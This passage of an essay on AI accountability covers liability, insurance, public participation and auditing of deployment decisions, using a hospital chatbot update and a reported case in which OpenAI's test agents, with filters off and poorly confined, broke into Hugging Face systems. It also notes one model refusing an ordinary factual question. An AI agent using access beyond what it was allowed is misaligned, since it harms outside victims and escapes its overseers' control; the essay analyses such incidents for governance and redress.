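Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for the agents' records and, as reparation, $100 million of computing for cyber defence (Ticong, 2026, *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*). Delangue believed that OpenAI had meant no harm, and according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026), he made this request instead of suing. Providing $100 million of computing would cost OpenAI less than that if it had spare capacity. Even so, few victims could hope to get as much attention by posting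 a demand on social media, and the owners of the four other accounts probably couldn't.

Who gets redress also depends on how the market is organised. In Hopkins and colleagues' sepsis case, an update to a speech model corrupts the patient records that a second model reads. They consider this case in three simplified markets. In a vertically integrated market, one firm supplies the whole chain and competes with a few similar firms. In a horizontally integrated market, a single firm makes both models, while the records platform and the hospitals stay independent. In a free market, the hospital contracts separately with many small firms.

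| Market | Recourse | Repair | Reparation | Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical integration | Hard: the hospital can't drop one part of the bundle | Technically easiest, but the firm sets the priorities | Unlikely: the firm can blame how the hospital used the product | The firm can test and stage updates alone; outsiders see little |
| Horizontal integration | May mean giving up both models | The records platform may spot the change and negotiate | Weak if hospitals have no alternative | The platform can monitor updates if the others cooperate |
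| Free market | Easy to switch sepsis models, but the new one may read the same bad records | Hard if the firms don't know about each other | Refunds are likely; lawsuits are fairly simple if the cause is traceable | Firms have reasons to adopt shared standards |

The table is based on reasoning about an invented case, and real markets mix the three arrangements. In that case, the integrated firm is best placed to find and fix the fault but has the least reason to admit it. The hospital with the night chatbot is closest to the middle row, except that it has no records platform monitoring the AI company's updates. If ten hospitals each missed one extra urgent case in the same week, each would probably put it down to bad luck.

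### Whom the law holds responsible

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the obvious US statute for the Hugging Face case, may not apply. As a legal analysis on Mondaq points out, the Act requires intent, and no person at OpenAI intended to hack anyone. The analysis suggests that negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, may fit better, because OpenAI chose to switch off the filters and its test environment failed to confine the agents.

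The evidence on negligence looks bad for OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Delangue told Fortune that constantly checking agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring". He is not a neutral source, but a court could ask other developers whether they do this.

The first lawsuit from outsiders came on 29 September, when a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the break-in either knowingly or by wilful blindness, and that responding to the incident diverted the group's work and resources. It wants a court order against further unauthorised access. OpenAI calls the suit meritless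 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Private plaintiffs can't win damages under this law, so even a complete victory would only help prevent future break-ins and would pay Hugging Face nothing.

California has also barred defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own. Air Canada made a similar argument in 2024 after its chatbot misinformed a customer about fares. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800. Under the California rule, victims must still prove the rest of their case.

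The standard of reasonable care for a frontier developer is unsettled. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that voluntary standards already matter, because US courts can ask what was reasonable rather than what was usual. They cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat owner was held liable for lost cargo because its tugs had no working radios. Few tugs carried radios, but one cost little compared with the cargo. By the same logic, a court could hold a developer to the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, which calls for a plan to halt unacceptably risky systems.

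Kierans and colleagues conclude that many developers appeared to be in breach of a duty of care because they had published no such plan. This is too strong as a prediction about lawsuits, since a missing plan creates liability only if it helped cause the harm. The nuclear industry is a better precedent for misuse, because nuclear operators remain liable for damage by third parties if they failed to take adequate security measures. A similar rule would let the 17 organisations sue Anthropic if its safeguards had been inadequate.

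The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make it easier for injured people to get compensation. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and covers software, including AI systems and updates under the manufacturer's control. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A court can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof too difficult. If the hospital were in Lisbon, the man with chest pain might have a claim against the AI company as well as the hospital. Only individuals can get compensation under the directive, so a company in Hugging Face's position would get nothing. A separate AI Liability Directive would have helped people bring negligence claims, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

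### When the damage exceeds what the company can pay

Winning a lawsuit is worth only as much as the loser can pay. Let *p* be the yearly probability of a harm, *L* its size, and *A* the most the company can pay. The company's expected payment is *p* × min(*L*, *A*). The victims' expected uncompensated loss is:

*p* × (*L* − min(*L*, *A*))

If a company with $5 billion in assets had a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion in damage (these figures are invented), victims would bear expected losses of $450 million a year and the company at most $50 million. A company that can't pay for all the damage it might do has too little reason to be careful or to insure itself, which the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 paper.

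Suppose an AI company's system is expected to cause $500 million of damage a year, but the company can't pay in full, so its expected liability is only $50 million. A safeguard costing $40 million a year would halve the probability of harm, preventing $250 million of expected damage. If the company must pay for any harm it causes, the safeguard saves it only $25 million, so it doesn't buy it. If the company must pay only when it is negligent, and a court would treat the safeguard as part of reasonable care, buying it removes the whole $50 million of expected liability, so the company buys it. A stricter rule can therefore lead to less care when the company can't pay in full. If the safeguard cost $100 million a year, the company wouldn't buy it under either rule, even though it would still prevent $250 million of expected damage.

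A developer's stock market value is a poor measure of *A*. Most of that value comes from expected future profit, which a catastrophe would destroy just as the claims arrived. Shareholders can lose what they invested but don't have to pay anything more.

Compulsory insurance could raise *A*. With $10 billion of cover on top of the company's own $5 billion, the victims' uncompensated loss would fall from $450 million to $350 million a year. An insurer would also have a reason to inspect the developer's safeguards and charge more for weak ones.

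Some insurers have been moving to limit their coverage of AI losses. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Two months earlier, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer their own exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them. Some insurers at Lloyd's of London do cover losses from faulty chatbots.

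Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because a bad model update can hit thousands of deployers on the same day, while a fire usually burns one factory. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of losses at once. The newspaper also reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though another source said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million is less than 1% of the $50 billion in the example.

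An exclusion in the hospital's insurance policy would matter more to the man with chest pain. A large hospital could pay him from its own funds, but a small clinic might go bankrupt, and he would then have to share its remaining assets with its other creditors.

Kierans and colleagues propose a bargain modelled on the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps nuclear operators' liability at what the industry's insurance can pay. A federal body would certify developers with good safety practices, and certified developers would get a liability cap. Developers would document dangerous capabilities they discover during training and set up independent safety boards with the power to halt development. One of the paper's four authors works at Hugging Face, which became a victim the following year.

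The cap would lower *A*. A $2 billion cap would raise the victims' uncompensated loss in the example to $480 million a year. But victims would still be better off if certification reduced the yearly probability from 1% to below about 0.94%. A serious inspection could plausibly achieve that, but extra paperwork alone probably would not. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that a cap on payments does not limit the damage itself.

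### Paying for harm without fault

Strict liability makes a developer pay for harm no matter how careful it was. It appeals to many people who worry about bystanders, because a victim wouldn't have to prove what went wrong inside a company whose records are secret. Critics have three main objections.

Strict liability could deter useful releases. Suppose a model earns its developer $50 million, is worth another $400 million to people who use it free of charge, and causes $100 million of expected harm to strangers. Releasing it makes society $350 million better off, but a developer that must pay for all the harm loses $50 million and withholds the model. Defenders of strict liability can reply that the developer could charge its users or that a government could subsidise the model. If neither happens, releasing the model without strict liability leaves strangers to bear $100 million of expected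 harm so that other people can use it free of charge.

Causation is also often uncertain. Suppose the hospital's old chatbot model would have missed 10 urgent cases a year and the new one misses 16. The update caused six of the late treatments, but nobody can tell which six. The chance that it caused any given patient's late treatment is 6 in 16, or 37.5%. A court that requires each patient to show that the update more likely than not caused the delay would award nothing to any of them. Strict liability doesn't solve this, because it removes only the need to show fault.

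Courts could instead make the company pay each of the 16 patients 37.5% of their loss, which would add up to the right total. California's Supreme Court did something similar in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* in 1980. Women whose mothers had taken a harmful pregnancy drug couldn't identify which company had made it, so the court let them recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. Other courts have rarely adopted this approach, and it would be harder to apply to AI because models differ from one another much more than copies of the same drug do.

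The remaining objection is that users are sometimes at fault. In November 2025 OpenAI answered a lawsuit over the suicide of a 16-year-old, Adam Raine, partly by arguing that he had misused ChatGPT. Many people find that argument hard to accept when the user is a child, but it is stronger against a company that ignores clear instructions. If developers paid for all the harm, the hospital might also stop checking its chatbot's answers. Courts already reduce an award in proportion to the claimant's share of the fault, and they can do the same under strict liability.

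None of the three objections has much force in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI ran the test mainly for its own purposes and has accepted that its agents did the damage, and Hugging Face was not a party to the test. Strict liability for harm to outsiders during a developer's own tests would therefore be much easier to defend than strict liability for everything a released model does. But it would not change the position of most of the hospital's patients.

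### Deaths that no payment can cover

The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million. At that value, 100,000 deaths come to $1.3 trillion, more than the combined capital of the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. No developer could pay that much. Governments would have to pay with money from taxpayers, including the victims' families. Japan doesn't limit nuclear operators' liability, but TEPCO, which operated the Fukushima plant, couldn't meet the claims alone after the 2011 disaster, and the state took control of the company in 2012.

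Larger payments wouldn't compensate the people who lose the most, because they are dead. The money goes to their relatives, and courts usually calculate it from lost income and the relatives' own suffering. The $13 million figure is extrapolated from what people accept for small risks of death. Someone who would take an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death for $1,300 wouldn't necessarily accept $13 million to be killed.

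Compensation also depends on insurers, courts and taxpayers, and a very large disaster could ruin all of them at once. If AI killed all humans, compensation would be impossible. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of this happening within a decade above 10%, though many others think that estimate is far too high.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil suggested in 2024 that courts should collect part of the money early. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been an uninsurable one, the developer would pay punitive damages that reflect the larger risk. Suppose that in the earlier example such a warning incident happens in one year out of ten. An extra $4.5 billion in damages per incident would make the company pay the missing $450 million a year on average, while it still had the money to do so.

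The idea makes good use of near misses, which otherwise cost developers little. But a judge would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and the US Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation. For an incident that caused $10 million of damage, they would usually be less than $100 million, about a fiftieth of what the example requires. A developer would still have some reason to be more careful, but the people it endangered would be no better insured. On the map, the redress entry for deaths on this scale should be "none possible", whatever insurance the developer has.

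## Methods for giving affected people a say

People exposed to a risk have good reason to want a say beforehand, because compensation comes too late for some harms and is never paid for others. A hospital could tell its patients that the model behind its chatbot is about to change, ask them what they think, or let them refuse the change. Only letting them refuse guarantees that patients who prefer the old model can keep it.

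### Arnstein's ladder

In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on citizen participation for the US housing department, ranked ways of involving residents on eight rungs, by how much power residents get over the programmes that affect them. On the bottom two (manipulation and therapy), officials try to educate or cure residents instead of listening to them. She called the next three (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism. In placation, a few residents get seats on a board where officials can outvote them. Residents have real power only on the top three rungs (partnership, delegated power and citizen control).

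Some AI projects still fit the "therapy" rung of Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation. Ajmani and colleagues cite a review of participatory AI projects that found numerous research papers in which researchers tried to "fix" participants' opinions.

The table applies seven common methods to the chatbot update, starting with the one that transfers the least power.

| Method | Who is invited | What they are told | How views are combined | Who must act on the result |
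|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Nobody; patients just get a message | The model will change | No views to combine | Nobody |
| Comment | Anyone who sees the announcement | The draft plan | Staff read and sort the comments | Nobody, unless a law requires a reply |
| Consultation | Patients the company selects | Whatever the company chooses to show | Averages, votes or a summary by staff | Nobody; the company decides |
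| Deliberation | A random sample, usually paid | Briefings from several sides, answers from experts | Discussion, then a vote or survey | Whoever promised to respond |
| Seats on a body | A few patient representatives | The body's papers, often in confidence | Usually a majority vote | The company, if the body's rules bind it |
| Bargaining | An organisation with members, such as the nurses' union | What law or contract entitles it to know | Negotiators agree terms, members vote | Both sides, under the contract |
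| Veto | Whoever holds the right to refuse | Enough to decide, if the rules are good | A vote, or one refusal | The company, which must stop |

Critics of Arnstein accept that power matters but doubt it is the only thing worth measuring. Jonathan Tritter and Alison McCallum argued in *The Snakes and Ladders of User Involvement* (2006) that the ladder leaves out how well a process works and what different people want from it. Archon Fung's *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance* (2006) separated three things: who takes part, how they exchange views and reach decisions, and how much authority they have.

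Fung separates who takes part from how much power they have, and an analyst of the chatbot needs to record both. Ten patients who are all fluent in English could hold a veto and never notice that the new model fails people who write in a second language. A well-chosen sample with no formal power might find the problem within an hour, but the company could ignore it.

### The public constitution of 2023

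In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, let members of the public write principles for a language model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes each step. The model is long outdated, but few later processes have been published in as much detail.

A constitution in this sense is a written list of principles for a model's behaviour. During training, an AI system picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and the model learns from those choices.

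A survey firm recruited US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but its tools couldn't match them by race. The researchers also screened out anyone who knew nothing about generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They cite a March 2023 survey in which 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded many people. Those people could still be affected by AI, for example by losing money to a criminal who uses a chatbot.

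The participants used a modified version of Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers started it off with 21 examples, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution. Each participant generally had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. The paper reports 1,002 participants, 1,127 submitted statements and 38,252 votes. (Its two groups of voters add up to 1,094 people, and its average of 34 votes each fits that number better.)

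After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they judged irrelevant, 275 statements remained. Because their model had no way to report anything, they removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity. An agent that can send emails can make such reports, so the same suggestion would need serious consideration today.

#### Counting votes by group

Polis sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of each group that agreed with it:

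score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Suppose group A has 700 people and group B has 300. If 98% of A and 60% of B agree with a statement, it has 87% support overall but scores only 0.59. A statement with 86% support in both groups is slightly less popular overall but scores 0.74.

Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95, which put the cut-off at about 0.72. In the example, only the less popular of the two statements would get in.

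*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. I think that is only partly right, because the score protects a minority large and distinctive enough to form its own group but does little for a smaller one. If 30 people who use screen readers vote like everyone else on most statements, Polis will put them in a larger group, and all 30 could reject a statement without lowering its score much.

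#### Training and comparing the models

The researchers merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version emphasized impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities more, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

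Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. Both scored about 72% on a test of general knowledge and 85% on school mathematics. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine areas of a standard test, including disability. Human raters found no clear difference in helpfulness. They slightly preferred the model trained on Anthropic's constitution for harmlessness, by 22 points on a chess-style rating scale, which corresponds to preferring it in about 53 of 100 comparisons.

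When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer. The public's model seemed to decline political questions more often, though, and its answers matched Americans' opinions less well, by two or three percentage points across the political spectrum. People may want a chatbot that keeps out of politics, and the participants had asked for impartiality, so these results do not necessarily mean the public process failed.

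These tests did not directly measure whether the model obeyed its constitution. According to *C3AI* (2025), nobody had yet investigated how closely models trained this way follow specific principles. The participants never voted on what the model should do when two principles conflict. The researchers left that to the model, although people who agree that an AI should be helpful and harmless can disagree sharply about how it should answer a question on drug doses.

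The experiment led to one change in a publicly available product. In March 2024, Anthropic added a principle about respect for disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models and credited this research. Anthropic chose the principle, and the participants had no right to insist that it adopt the other ideas.

### What companies have asked since

#### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI publishes its rules for how models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company compared that document with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. A third of them lived in the United States, and all participants had to be able to read English.

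Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. The participants did not review the Model Spec itself. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

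The 80% agreement is hard to interpret. OpenAI points out that the ranking model was earlier trained on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, an AI model proposed changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. The researcher, unlike the automated method, noticed that participants would want a model to pick up indirect hints of suicidal intent. OpenAI didn't check the final proposals with the participants.

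OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. According to LLMBase, the company clarified its rule on political content for broad audiences but did not adopt proposals to allow tailored political content or erotica for adults. OpenAI explains that participants judged answers in isolation, without weighing, for example, erotica against children's safety. That is a fair reason for caution, but OpenAI designed the study and could have asked about the trade-off.

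Seven weeks later, Sam Altman publicly defended a decision to allow erotica for adults (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). OpenAI later postponed the plan. The survey's participants had no vote on the rejection, the reversal or the delay.

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a broad group of people from different parts of the company, such as research, legal and communications, approves the final version. Public feedback is one of several things they consider.

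#### Anthropic and Meta

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new, much longer constitution for Claude. Anthropic's staff wrote it with comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models, and did not repeat the public vote of 2023. Anthropic also used an AI interviewer to ask roughly 81,000 people what they hoped for and feared from AI, but only people who already used Claude could take part.

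In October 2023 Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative forum in which 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. Participants read briefing material, talked in small groups, questioned experts and answered the same survey before and after. A year later Meta held another forum, on AI agents, with people from countries including India and Nigeria. This method gives people time to learn and change their minds, which a single survey doesn't. But Meta treated the results as advice, and participants did not vote on any release.

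#### Microsoft's six weeks

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for the models it builds itself and gave the public six weeks to comment. It had already consulted business leaders, focus groups drawn from the public, and experts in law, philosophy, linguistics and other fields, according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*.

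Microsoft's draft code takes priority over the instructions of the business running a model, which in turn take priority over the user's. No customer can switch off its bans on help with weapons or mass surveillance, for example. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that the company asked whether "human flourishing" is concrete enough to evaluate and how the code should deal with several AI systems working together. The company also left open how a model should treat someone in a sensitive state, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*.

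Microsoft asked for comments at a good time, because it had not yet trained any models on the code. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that the company promised to publish what it learned and a revised version by the end of 2026. Microsoft also promised to use that version from 2027. The clearest evidence that the comments influenced the code would be a rule that changed between the two versions, together with the comments that led to the change.

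Microsoft does not have to make such a change or explain why it made none. US federal agencies also invite comments on many draft rules, but they must respond to significant comments, and a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored them. A company could promise the same kind of written reply, but nobody could enforce that promise without a contract or law.

#### People who were not invited

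People whom nobody had consulted won some of the clearest changes, such as the subscribers who got GPT-4o back. In October 2025, OpenAI strengthened the protections against imitating real people in its video app Sora 2 after the actor Bryan Cranston and his union, SAG-AFTRA, complained. The subscribers had leverage through their fees, and Cranston and the union had it through fame and possible legal claims, but a household beside a data centre has none of these.

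### Behaviour and release

Nearly all of these consultations concerned how a model should behave, which is a separate decision from whether, when, and to whom a company should release it. If the hospital's patients voted for a chatbot that asks more follow-up questions, the AI company could make that change in the next version and still install it before anyone had tested it on urgent cases.

Rules about a model's behaviour can also protect people who never use it. A rule against helping with cyberattacks protects a dentist with an old server, as long as the model follows it. But if the company publishes the model's weights, a criminal can retrain the model to help with attacks. In that case, the dentist would have needed a say in the decision to publish the weights.

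Microsoft's draft forbids models to resist correction or shutdown. Rosenbacke and colleagues think this is the right rule for models, but say it leaves open who has the power to correct or shut them down and who decides to use it. People could comment on the rule for six weeks without gaining any influence over who fills either role.

A yes-or-no vote on a release conveys little information. Patients might reject an update because of one fault that the company could fix in a week. It would be better to ask them what conditions the update must meet before release. One condition might be that the new model detects at least as many urgent cases as the old one in every language. This gives patients influence over the release without asking them to judge the software.

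### Contracts and local consent

A company that disagrees with the people it consults can still do as it planned, but under a binding arrangement such as a contract, it has to negotiate, comply or face a penalty.

#### Union contracts

Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. The agreement that ended the strike barred studios from treating AI-generated text as source material, which could have reduced writers' pay and credit. Studios also couldn't require writers to use AI and had to tell them if any material they were given was AI-generated. The writers' union negotiated the agreement, its members voted on it, and it bound the studios.

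That same year the Culinary Union in Las Vegas got large casino companies to agree to give workers up to six months' notice of new technology, and to pay severance of $2,000 for each year worked if technology eliminates a job. The casinos can still automate jobs, but they bear part of the cost that would otherwise fall on workers.

Union members can also enforce such terms. The news site Politico had agreed to give its journalists' union 60 days' notice of AI that would significantly change their work. In 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the AI terms of the contract when it introduced two AI products. Unlike the participants in OpenAI's survey, the journalists had a written promise and someone independent to interpret it, so they could go to arbitration.

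German law gives workers some of these rights. An elected works council must agree before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff, and if the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. When the council has to assess an AI system, it can bring in an expert at the employer's expense. But in 2024 a Hamburg labour court found that a works council couldn't block employees from using ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer had no access to the data.

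All these agreements constrain employers that use AI and protect their staff, but they don't bind developers or cover customers, freelancers or people who were never hired. In the hospital, the nurses' union could bargain for a month's notice of each new model and for a nurse to check every message that mentions chest pain. Patients would benefit too, but only while their interests matched the nurses'. Both groups want more nurses on the night line, but patients may also want faster answers.

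#### Consent to data centres

Local governments often control what people can build on the land that data centres need. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a large planned data centre that would have used the city's water. The developer still pursued the project outside the city limits, but the vote led it to switch to a cooling design that needed far less water.

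Notice is the weakest method in the table, but courts can enforce it. In the same month, a Virginia judge voided the rezoning for a complex of up to 37 data centres because Prince William County had not properly notified the public.

Local consent works less well when the harm crosses a boundary. A vote in Mississippi on the Southaven turbines would have left out the neighbours in Tennessee. Local consent also requires local authority, and most Texas counties have little power over land use. A veto in one town can push a project towards a poorer town that needs the tax revenue and can't afford lawyers. Regional rules on noise, exhaust and electricity costs would protect the poorer town better than a veto of its own.

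### Four criticisms and their remedies

The most common complaint about participatory AI is that organisers make the important decisions before involving participants. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Fernando Delgado, Stephen Yang and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 research papers and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. Most projects asked people for narrow input, such as their preferences about a design, and few let them decide what to build or whether to build anything. Delgado and colleagues sort projects by whether participants are consulted, included, treated as collaborators or given ownership, and ask organisers to be clear about which they are offering. If organisers say that they will read comments but may change nothing, people can decide whether commenting is worth their time.

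In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which a company uses people's involvement to make a product look fair. They also note that much participation is unpaid or unacknowledged work. Everyone who labels a picture to prove they are human, for example, contributes to AI, usually without knowing it. Sloane and her colleagues call on organisers to recognise this work, fit participation to its setting and learn from past failures. Paying participants solves part of the problem. If a hospital asks 50 patients to spend three hours each testing a chatbot, paying them $25 an hour costs $3,750, which is little compared with the cost of one emergency admission.

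Payment doesn't give anyone power. *Power to the People?* (2022), by Abeba Birhane, William Isaac and colleagues, argues that companies can co-opt participation and that it can't replace democratic government. One of the paper's examples is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that collected hundreds of hours of recordings in its community's language, refused to hand them to outside companies and built its own speech technology. The community could refuse because it held the data, which put it in a stronger position than writers whose work a developer has already copied.

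Surveys of about 1,000 people can estimate well what most of a population thinks, but they include few of the people who face most of the risk. If one person in 500 is at high risk from a release, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about two of them. In the hospital, patients who write in a second language are 5% of the total but have five of the six extra missed cases. A fair sample of 100 patients would include five of these patients, and a simple majority vote could easily go against all five. Organisers can recruit more of the exposed people or give them their own panel, and should report their answers separately either way.

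The hardest criticism to answer applies especially to frontier models, which have no single setting that determines who should take part. In the research on child-welfare algorithms that Ajmani and colleagues describe, it is fairly clear that social workers, parents and officials should take part. Tantalaki and colleagues found that the harms people expect depend on the setting, so asking them what they think of "the model" will produce vague answers.

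In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (2024), Harini Suresh, Emily Tseng and colleagues propose a "subfloor", a layer between the general model and its individual uses. People in one field, such as clinical care or journalism, would share data, tests and rules there, and each product in the field would build on them. For example, patients and nurses from many hospitals could agree on 300 test messages about chest pain, in ten languages, and hospitals could refuse any update that did worse on them.

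This would have helped the man with chest pain more than a global survey on model behaviour. But the subfloor needs money and staff, and it has no power over the developer unless enough hospitals require the tests before buying. It also does little for bystanders, because the crimes and accidents that harm them fall outside any field that someone could organise.

### Secrecy and speed

A developer can't disclose everything it knows about an unreleased model in order to hold a public vote. A detailed report on how a model breaks into old servers would help attackers as well as the businesses that run those servers, such as dental practices, and competitors would learn from it too. But companies can also use secrecy to avoid embarrassment.

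Affected people also have little time to respond. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol a week after GPT-6 Sol, so a six-week consultation starting at the first release would have ended five weeks after the second model replaced it. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that this speed is a choice, and propose that developers publish how long they took to build a system and how long they took to check it. Developers could easily add the number of days affected people had to respond, which would often be zero.

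One way to save time is to consult affected people once a year on standing conditions for releases and have delegates check whether each release meets them. The delegates would see confidential test results. Unlike the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, whom the developers chose for their technical skill, the delegates would represent the people affected.

Delegates like these already exist in other fields. German works councillors see business secrets and have a legal duty to keep them. In the United States, the boards that review medical research must include at least one person with no other tie to the institution and one whose main concerns are not scientific. The institution's managers can't approve a study that the board has refused. But the outsider typically has one vote among several, which Arnstein would probably have called placation.

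A panel for a frontier developer might have 12 members, chosen by patients' groups, consumer advocates, small businesses and unions, with at least four from outside the developer's home country. The panel could have its own technical adviser and the power to delay a release for two weeks if the release failed a standing condition. It would publish its vote immediately and its reasons once it was safe to do so. A shared fund like the one proposed for supervisors could pay the members.

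Such delegates would find it hardest to consult the people they represent after seeing confidential information. Britain's special advocates, who represent people in cases involving secret evidence, often about national security, have this difficulty. Once they have read the evidence, they generally can't discuss the case with the person they represent without permission, so they may not learn that he has an innocent explanation. A patients' delegate could still take detailed instructions before seeing a model's test results. For example, she could ask people who write in a second language how they describe chest pain, then check whether the tests included those words.

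## Using the map to audit a deployment decision

A map records who decided, who gained and who lost. An auditor compares that record with what should have happened and lists the problems that somebody has to fix. The auditor might be a company's own employee, an outside firm, a regulator, or a patients' group working from public documents. All can follow the same procedure, but the patients' group will have to mark far more entries "no access".

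### Collecting the records

The auditor first writes down one decision and when it took effect, such as "the AI company replaced the model behind the hospital's chatbot at 9 p.m. on Wednesday 4 March". The exact time matters because only earlier warnings, such as a safety researcher's objection on 3 March, could have changed the decision.

The auditor then collects approvals, dissent, test results, contracts and incident reports. Approvals show who agreed and what they agreed to. Dissent is harder to find, because it often sits in chat messages or was never written down, so the auditor should interview staff without their managers present. Test results should include any tests staff ran but left out of the summary. Incident reports have to come from the hospital as well as the AI company, because the company doesn't see when a patient arrives two days late. If the company keeps the decision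 register that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, much of this will already be in one place.

The auditor also logs every request for a record, with the date and the answer, and reports any refusals in the findings. Otherwise, a company could improve its result by withholding the worst documents.

### Testing a decision right

For each right on the map, the auditor asks four questions. Did the holder have the information? Did the holder have enough time? Could the holder actually stop the decision? Has anyone used or rehearsed that power? A "no" to any of the first three means the right did not work on this occasion. The auditor should not average the answers, because a "yes" to one cannot make up for a "no" to another.

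To check whether the decision-maker had the necessary information, the auditor picks the fact that mattered most and traces who knew it. Suppose the AI company's tests showed that the new model missed urgent cases more often when patients wrote in a second language. If the head of product approved the update after reading a one-page summary that gave only the overall result, she lacked that information, even if the full figures were in an annex.

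Time can be tested with a simple inequality. The holder had enough time if:

time from warning to effect ≥ time to review + time to stop

Suppose the hospital's medical director learned of the update at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, 36 hours before it took effect. Her staff would have needed 70 hours to try the new model on real messages and two more to switch the chatbot off, twice the time they had.

An auditor can test whether someone has power over a deployment by asking what would have happened if they had said no. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that before a rocket launch, one "no-go" from any station holds the rocket, and nobody at that station has to persuade anyone first. A safety researcher who must persuade the chief executive can only advise. The auditor should also find out what happened to the last person who refused, since people will seldom use a right to refuse if they lose their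 jobs for it.

A company that has never had a reason to stop anything will do badly on the last question unless rehearsals count too. An auditor can ask the medical director, without warning, to switch off a test copy of the chatbot, and time her. The drill will reveal within minutes if the only password belongs to a technician who is on holiday. But the auditor should not rank companies by how often they stop things, because frequent stops may come from careful supervision or, as Rosenbacke and colleagues note, from weak checks earlier on.

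The results for the update might look like this:

| Holder and right | Information | Time | Power to stop | Used or rehearsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of product: approve or refuse the update | No: the summary left out results by language | Yes | Yes | Refused an update last year |
| Safety team: advise | Yes | Yes | No | No power to use |
| Medical director: switch off the chatbot | No: the notice did not mention the tests | No: 36 hours, 72 needed | Yes | Never |

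Only people who could not stop the update knew about the fault. This can happen without anyone in the table behaving badly.

### Testing an exposed group

For each exposed group, the auditor asks whether anyone identified it, told it, heard it and gave it a way to obtain redress.

The company has identified a group only if a document written before the decision names the group and describes what could happen to it. "Users" is too broad to count as naming patients who write in a second language.

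Telling people means reaching them before they are exposed, in words they understand, and telling them what they can do about it. For a patient who reads only Portuguese, a notice in English that the hospital "has upgraded its digital assistant" meets none of these requirements. A notice in Portuguese that advises anyone with chest pain to ring the nurse would meet all three.

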